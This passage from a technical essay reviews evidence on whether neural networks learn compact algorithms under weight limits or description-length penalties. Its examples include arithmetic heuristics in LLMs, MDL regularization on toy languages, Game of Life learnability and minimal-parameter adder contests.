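Two results count against the claim that compression requires a limited number of weights. Farné and colleagues' wide learners generalized while storing every exception. In Qiu and colleagues' requential coding experiments, larger networks had shorter codes at equal loss. A larger collection of heuristics could explain better predictions alone, but it would not easily explain a shorter code at the same loss.

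### Arithmetic in large language models

Arithmetic is a good place to look for compact algorithms in language models, because a short, well-known procedure can answer a limitless number of questions. Nikankin and colleagues found that the models they studied used a bag of heuristics instead of such an algorithm. To check whether the heuristics were only an early stage, they examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in its training. The first copy that was good at arithmetic, saved after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps, already relied on heuristics. At every later stage, switching off 25 of the relevant heuristic neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero. The set of heuristics changed gradually, and no other mechanism replaced it.

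The heuristics also shared fewer components across operations than a short program would. In Llama 3 8B, roughly 45% of the neurons important for each of the four basic operations were not important for any of the other three. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) likewise found largely distinct circuits for addition and subtraction, although a program could subtract by adding a negative number. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) builds on the heuristic account and notes that removing the arithmetic neurons badly damages arithmetic while leaving many other abilities comparatively intact.

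*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that models of the same kind do use an algorithm to add. According to the paper, three language models represent each number as a point on a helix, a curve that circles while moving steadily forward. They add with the "Clock" algorithm, which combines the helices for a and b into one for a + b, much as the small modular-addition network combined angles. In one of the models, layers 14 to 18 do this, and later layers convert the result into an answer. A nine-parameter formula for the helix of a + b fitted some of the model's internal states better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions.

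The two accounts may describe the same mechanism at different levels. A wave with a long period is high for one range of answers and low for the rest, so a neuron that responds to it could appear to follow a rule for answers between 150 and 180. A neuron that responds to a wave with period 2 would appear to follow a rule for even numbers. Nikankin and colleagues accept that waves play a part, but regard them as only part of the explanation because many other features contribute. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) tries to connect the two lines of evidence with a layer-by-layer account of addition in Llama 3 8B.

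The way models tokenize numbers may also matter. Llama 3 8B encodes every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input doesn't contain the separate digits that the school method uses. Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model with one token per digit might work differently. *Modular Arithmetic* finds separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds in language models, and reports that sums with and without carries use the same mechanisms.

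If the heuristic account is right, replacing Llama 3 8B's arithmetic heuristics with an algorithm would still barely reduce its loss. About 500,000 sums of two numbers have an answer of at most 1,000, and a complete table of the answers takes about 5 million bits, less than 0.04% of the network's estimated capacity. If the heuristics take up as much room as the table, replacing them with an algorithm of negligible size would free 5 million bits. Even at the scaling-law estimate of 45 to 82 bits saved per bit of capacity, the encoded training text would become only 225 to 410 million bits shorter, out of 44 trillion, and the loss would fall by less than one part in 100,000.

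A limit on weights can therefore tightly constrain a whole network while putting almost no pressure on any single skill. The pressure is greater where one algorithm could replace shortcuts across many tasks, but all of those tasks must be able to use it. Small transformers can share a circuit across tasks. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a transformer learned modular addition both with plain numbers and with letters that stood for numbers. Attention first fetched the values, and the same later circuit added them in both cases. Sharing was easy because both kinds of question reached that circuit in the same form. If other tasks needed a skill at an earlier layer, the network would need a second copy of it.

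Models that write out their reasoning can avoid that duplication, since the same weights can process one column of digits after another. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studies written-out addition in such models. It reports no known earlier work that demonstrated a conventional algorithm in a reasoning model. It cites strong evidence that carries remain difficult even for frontier models, because they link one part of the calculation to another. The paper finds no consensus on whether language models reason abstractly or depend on memory and heuristics, and predicts that the answer will be a mixture.

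## Training with an explicit penalty

Several groups have added a description-length penalty to the training objective and compared the results with those of ordinary training. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) also tested a hard limit. They used artificial languages simple enough that they could check whether a network was exactly right.

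### A cap and a penalty on six small languages

A short grammar generates each language's strings at random. In one language, every string is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's. Others consist of matched brackets, nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), or sentences from a tiny fragment of English, such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". A network predicts each string one symbol at a time, as a language model does. It has to count to handle the equal runs, and it needs a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first, to match two kinds of brackets.

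For each language, Abudy and colleagues had a "golden" network whose probabilities match the grammar's. They built some of these by hand and took others from earlier searches. Their code for a network lists its units, connections and weights, with each weight written as a fraction. The number of bits a weight takes depends on the digits in its fraction rather than on the weight's size, so 1/10 takes 13 bits, whereas 0.02234, which is 1,117/50,000, takes 57.

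This length changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot minimize it. The researchers instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with better scores. The changes could alter weights or add and remove units and connections. The starting population already included the right answer, the golden network, so the search only had to keep it.

They compared four objectives. The MDL objective adds the network's description length to the code length of 500 training strings. The L1 and L2 objectives add a penalty on the weights' absolute values and squares, respectively. The fourth uses the loss alone but caps description length at three times the golden network's. The table gives each final network's description length in bits, followed by the percentage by which its test loss exceeded the lowest possible.

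| Language | Golden | MDL | L1 | L2 | Loss alone, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs of a and b | 139 | 139; 0.1% | 460; 0.2% | 600; 11.4% | 430; 13.0% |
| Equal runs of a, b and c | 241 | 241; 0.0% | 366; 0.1% | 602; 3.2% | 736; 0.6% |
| Matched brackets | 113 | 113; 0.1% | 753; 7.5% | 1,140; 10.7% | 353; 15.1% |
| Two kinds of brackets | 579 | 327; 2.0% | 1,629; 16.1% | 2,248; 21.3% | 1,757; 12.5% |
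| Nested sums | 967 | 431; −0.4% | 1,268; 1.0% | 1,200; 1.4% | 3,004; 7.0% |
| Toy English | 870 | 414; 2.0% | 1,215; 12.6% | 1,330; 21.0% | 2,625; 39.4% |

The capped networks used all the space allowed and exceeded the stated cap by up to 4%. For matched brackets, the capped network is 240 bits longer than the MDL network and shortens the code for the training strings by 39 bits, a saving of 0.16 bits for each extra bit. In toy English, 2,211 extra bits saved 90, or 0.04 bits each. The two-part code rules out both additions because each extra bit in the network must save at least one bit in the data, whereas a cap allows any saving that fits. So even when a limit binds, the network can use the space to encode chance features of the 500 training strings.

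The cap was loose, however. A cap close to the golden network's length would have left little room for such accidents, but choosing it requires knowing that length in advance, which using the MDL objective does not. Every run also reused the same 500 strings, so memorizing them lowered the training loss in a way that it would not in single-epoch pretraining. All runs used the same random seed. In five of the six languages, the capped network gave zero probability to a symbol that the grammar allows, which makes the loss infinite. The researchers replaced each zero with a tiny positive number, and the exact percentages depend partly on this repair.

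For two of the languages, MDL selected a network that was not fully correct, so Abudy and colleagues' claim that it selects perfect solutions over approximations is too strong. With two kinds of brackets, the MDL search replaced the correct 579-bit network with a slightly wrong 327-bit one. This saved 252 bits of description and added only 9 bits to the code for the training strings. In toy English, the MDL network gave zero probability to a word that the grammar allows. Both choices are right by the two-part code, because with only 500 strings, describing the full rule takes more bits than it saves. On test strings, the bracket error adds about 0.05 bits per string, so the correct network would give the shorter total after about 5,000 strings.

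In a second experiment, the researchers kept the golden network's units and connections and let the search change only the weights. This is closer to what engineers do when they fix the size of a network. The capped networks' test loss was at most 1.3% too high on the three simplest languages, but it was 19.5% too high for two kinds of brackets, 21.3% for nested sums and 38.4% for toy English, compared with 0.0%, 0.1% and 0.8% under MDL. Even with a small, fixed number of weights, the networks could overfit considerably because each weight could take on more digits. In a real network, the number format limits those digits, so there is less room for this kind of overfitting.

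### Gradient descent from the right answer

Gradient descent may behave differently from a genetic search, so Abudy and colleagues also started gradient descent from correct weights. They could do this for three languages, using golden networks whose units all have usable gradients. When they trained on the loss alone, the weights for equal runs of a and b grew from 274 bits to 5,524, while the code for the training strings became 3 bits shorter. For three runs, the weights grew from 599 bits to 20,043 and the code became about 1 bit shorter. For matched brackets, the weights grew from 148 bits to 4,876 and the code became a quarter of a bit shorter.

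These large increases in code length can come from small changes in the weights. If a weight drifts from 1/2 to 0.499, its code grows from 9 bits to 41, although the network computes almost the same thing. Test loss rose by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Bits-back coding, which counts only the precision required for the predictions, would probably have shown a much smaller change. The runs are good evidence that the loss does nothing to keep weights simple, but they do not show that gradient descent replaced the counting algorithm with another.

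Adding an L1 or L2 penalty made the results worse. For matched brackets, the gap in test loss rose from 0.8% to 5.0% with L1 and to 4.4% with L2. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) had found a reason in an earlier study, *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*. It examined LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what enters and leaves their memory. They built an LSTM by hand for equal runs of a's and b's. One memory cell holds the number of a's minus the number of b's, and the count stays exact only if the gates are fully open or fully shut. This requires large weights, and the network uses 127. Encoded as a fraction, 127 takes only 19 bits, but an L2 penalty penalizes it heavily because its square is 16,129.

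Lan and colleagues then trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings. The best network was trained on runs of up to 21 letters and handled runs of up to 72. It failed at 73 because its count leaked slightly. Its training loss matched the hand-built network's to three digits, so the loss hardly distinguished a correct counter from a leaky one. Even with the weakest L1 or L2 penalty they tried, the trained network scored better than the hand-built one. Under MDL, the hand-built network scored better, with a total of about 3,900 bits compared with 5,900 for the trained one.

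The researchers examined only two-dimensional slices of the space around each network, so a shorter but incorrect network might exist elsewhere. They also did not train any networks with the MDL objective. They did show that weight decay can favor an incorrect network over a correct one when a description-length penalty favors the correct one. In the earlier case of modular addition, however, weight decay replaced a lookup table with an algorithm. Whether weight decay helps therefore depends on whether the algorithm works with small weights.

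### A penalty close to program length

The fraction code treats every weight separately, so it cannot use patterns across many weights to shorten the description, as a short program could. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) looked for a code for Transformers that comes close to program length and that gradient descent can minimize.

Their standard is a universal two-part code, whose shortest total for any dataset is at most a constant longer than that of any other two-part code. A single Transformer cannot meet it, because its layers limit how long it can compute and its context window limits its memory. Shaw and colleagues therefore consider a family of codes, one for each resource limit R. The family is asymptotically optimal if, for every R and every set of inputs X with labels Y,

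shortest total under code R ≤ min over f of [K_R(f) − log₂ p(Y | X; f)] + c.

Here K_R(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes the function f within the limit R, and c is a constant that does not depend on the data. As R grows, more programs become available, and the bound falls towards the universal code's total.

The proof that such a family exists uses a compiler that turns programs into Transformer weights. The compiled layers act as an interpreter, and the program is stored in a series of learned vectors placed before the input. Describing the interpreter takes the same number of bits for every program, so a network that runs a program of |z| bits can be described in |z| bits plus a constant. All layers must share one set of weights, as in a looped network, so that a longer computation does not need a longer description.

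A second proof replaces this custom code with a more general one, in which groups of weights share an adjustable prior with several peaks, much like Nowlan and Hinton's. The vectors beyond the end of the program don't affect the output, so with bits-back coding they add nothing to the description length.

The theory gives another reason not to equate a short program with a small network. By combining all their techniques for saving bits, Shaw and colleagues get a bound of |z| plus the logarithm of the memory limit. Without those techniques, the bound grows in proportion to the memory and the number of layers, much like the size of an ordinary weight file. If the program is stored in the network's feed-forward weights rather than in extra vectors, the number of weights their construction needs grows with the square of the program's length. A better construction might need fewer weights.

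Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee has limits. The constant matters for any real dataset, and simulating a Turing machine leaves most of a Transformer's strengths unused. Most importantly, the guarantee applies to the minimum of the objective, which training still has to find.

They tested this on parity, the one-line rule for whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Transformers that learn it on short strings usually fail on longer ones. Three networks answered every training question correctly:

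| Starting weights | Objective | Description of the weights | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Loss alone | Not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | Loss plus description length | 2.8 million bits | 60.4% |
| Compiled by hand | Loss plus description length | 870 bits | 100% |

The compiled network's description is about 3,200 times shorter than that of the network trained under the same objective. The objective clearly favours the right solution, but gradient descent does not reach it. Without the compiled network for comparison, the second row would have looked like evidence that a description-length penalty doesn't help.

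To find the cause, Shaw and colleagues trained a much smaller network to copy its input. Training again missed the short solution. The shared prior had several narrow peaks in the hand-set version, with the weights at those peaks, but it had collapsed into a single peak in the trained version. A plausible explanation is that random starting weights have no clusters, so a single wide curve describes them best at first. Once the peaks have merged, moving a weight to one of a few shared values doesn't save bits. Shaw and colleagues call the collapse only a potential cause, and they did not test a remedy.

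### Counting the nonzero weights

A cruder penalty is easier to minimize. The L0 penalty charges a fixed amount for every weight that is not zero. If each of these takes the same number of bits, it approximates a description length, although it leaves out the bits that say where they are. The penalty jumps at zero, so gradient descent needs a smooth substitute. Barth and von Petersenn (2025), in *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets*, compared several, including

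1 − e^(−β|w|).

With β = 5, the penalty is 0.05 for a weight of 0.01, 0.92 for a weight of 0.5, and almost exactly 1 for a weight of 2 or 127. Lan and colleagues' counter would therefore not incur a larger penalty for its large weights. But the penalty is nearly flat for large weights, so it barely pushes a large but useless weight towards zero. Another method uses an ordinary L1 penalty until it is clear which weights matter, deletes the rest, and then trains the remaining weights without a penalty.

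Barth and von Petersenn tried these methods on Transformers that predict Wikipedia text. They started with 308 million weights and compared the results with small networks trained on the loss alone, which again compares a penalty directly with a limit on weights. The table gives the combined size of the weights and the encoded text in megabytes.

| Text | 4 million weights | 25 million weights | 308 million weights | 308 million weights, L1 method |
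|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 70 | 146 | 1,270 | 61 |
| 1,232 | 254 | 306 | 1,410 | 214 |
| 6,160 | 1,130 | 1,080 | 2,060 | 971 |

The L1 method's total is 10 to 16% shorter than the better small network's. Some of this difference may come from testing only two small sizes, since a size in between could have done better. But Barth and von Petersenn also report that penalized networks predicted better than unpenalized ones with the same final number of weights. Training on the largest text took a single pass, apart from a brief final stage, so the advantage does not depend on repeating the text many times.

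The experiment matched the two approaches by final size, but the penalized networks used far more computation because they began with 308 million weights. It also measured only size and loss, so the penalized networks may simply contain a better selection of heuristics. Barth and von Petersenn acknowledge that counting nonzero weights misses symmetries and algorithmic patterns. They explain the result by arguing that a small architecture confines training to a poor part of the space of solutions, while a large one allows a wider search before the penalty removes unneeded weights.

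### When only the rule fits

If that explanation is right, a network with just enough weights for a rule should often fail to learn it. Springer and Kenyon (2020) found this in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells. A cell is alive at the next step if three of its eight neighbours are alive now, or if two are and the cell is alive. Springer and Kenyon set 25 weights by hand so that a small network applied this rule perfectly.

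They then trained the same 25-weight network from random starting points, on a million freshly generated grids. A cell and its neighbours can form 512 patterns, so a table of answers takes 512 bits. Larger networks can store 2 to 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, 25 weights hold 50 to 90 bits, which is enough for the rule but not for the table. A limit on weights should work best in this situation, yet only 3 of 64 networks learned the rule.

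Extra weights made training much more likely to succeed. Networks three times as wide as the smallest learned the rule more than half the time. For predicting two steps ahead, none of the smallest networks succeeded, and the success rate passed 50% only at four times the width. For three or more steps, even networks 24 times as wide did not pass 50%. Success also depended on lucky starting weights. Flipping the sign of one random weight in a successful starting point made training fail about 20% of the time.

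Springer and Kenyon relate this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network succeeds because some small part of it happens to start with suitable weights. The number of small parts grows quickly with width. The smallest network has two units in its first layer and one in its second. A network three times as wide has six and three, so it contains 15 × 3 = 45 overlapping versions of the smallest one. If each version had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. The versions share weights and train together, so the real odds differ, but the arithmetic shows why moderate widening can help so much.

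More recently, Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, kept the smallest network but changed the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Springer and Kenyon had used ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU failed in all 16 of the new runs. 15 of 16 runs succeeded with a function that squares its input, or with SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. All 128 runs succeeded with adjustable second-degree polynomials, which add a few trainable numbers.

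The likely reason is that a cell must have neither too few nor too many live neighbours to be alive at the next step. A ReLU's output never falls as its input grows, so the network has to balance several of them precisely to represent this rule, while a single parabola already has the right shape. Size alone therefore does not explain why the search failed. But choosing the parabola required some knowledge of the rule, and designers of language models lack such knowledge for most of what the training text contains.

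Springer and Kenyon found that the share of live cells in the training grids strongly affected the success rate. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) reports that a single well-chosen grid can be enough to train the smallest networks.

### The smallest adders

Two contests have since tested the same question on addition. Papailiopoulos maintains a 2026 leaderboard for the smallest Transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. It separates designed networks, whose weights someone chose, from trained networks, whose weights a general-purpose learning method found. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a similar contest for training the smallest adder.

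The first trained entries on Papailiopoulos's leaderboard had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. The best trained entry eventually had 62, although several entrants had seen accuracy collapse below about 800, which had looked like the minimum for the task. In March 2026, *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reported a trained network with 57 parameters that got all 10,010 test sums right. The best designed network on the leaderboard had 10 parameters, and in October *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) presented one with 5, produced by an AI research agent. Papailiopoulos's explanation for the difference is that designed weights do not have to be discoverable by gradient training.

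Zarechnev calls the difference a "discoverability gap". The gap was a factor of about 1.4 when the comparison was with designed networks of 36 to 40 parameters, and it is more than 11 against Ganesan's network. However, these ratios compare different architectures, and a parameter count is not a description length, since even ten numbers can have many digits. Under the rules, a number counts once however often the network reuses it, and fixed position codes and the architecture itself don't count. Much of a tiny adder's description is therefore in its program code rather than its weights.

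For the trained adders, too, the search for a compact solution took place partly outside training. Zarechnev's network places the ten digits along an arc of a circle, which takes 3 parameters instead of 20, and uses one small matrix for three jobs. Zarechnev, not gradient descent, made these choices over twelve rounds of redesign that began with 242 parameters. Zarechnev examined trained networks, looked for weights that had become nearly equal or useless, and built the pattern into the next version. Some constraints that had ruined a larger network worked in a smaller one, so Zarechnev had to try each one again at every size.

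Changing the training data turned occasional success into regular success. Long chains of carries, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, are rare among random sums, so Zarechnev added carry-heavy sums to the training data. When these made up 30% of the examples and were removed once accuracy passed a threshold, about one run in ten learned to add. When Zarechnev raised their share to 80% and phased them out on a fixed schedule, all three runs succeeded. The model was almost the same size, with 74 parameters instead of 75.

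The fourth premise of the argument from scarcity is that training finds the compact solution. This is usually false for the smallest networks, unless the designer matches the architecture or the data to the task. A language model has billions of weights, so it has plenty of starting points for a circuit as small as an adder, but it lacks the carefully chosen examples and built-in structure that made the small adders learnable. Tightening the limit would make a compact solution more valuable while removing the spare weights that help training find one. Training with a penalty avoids this conflict because it can start with a large network and shrink it. However, the parity experiment shows that a penalty does not solve the problem of finding the compact solution either.
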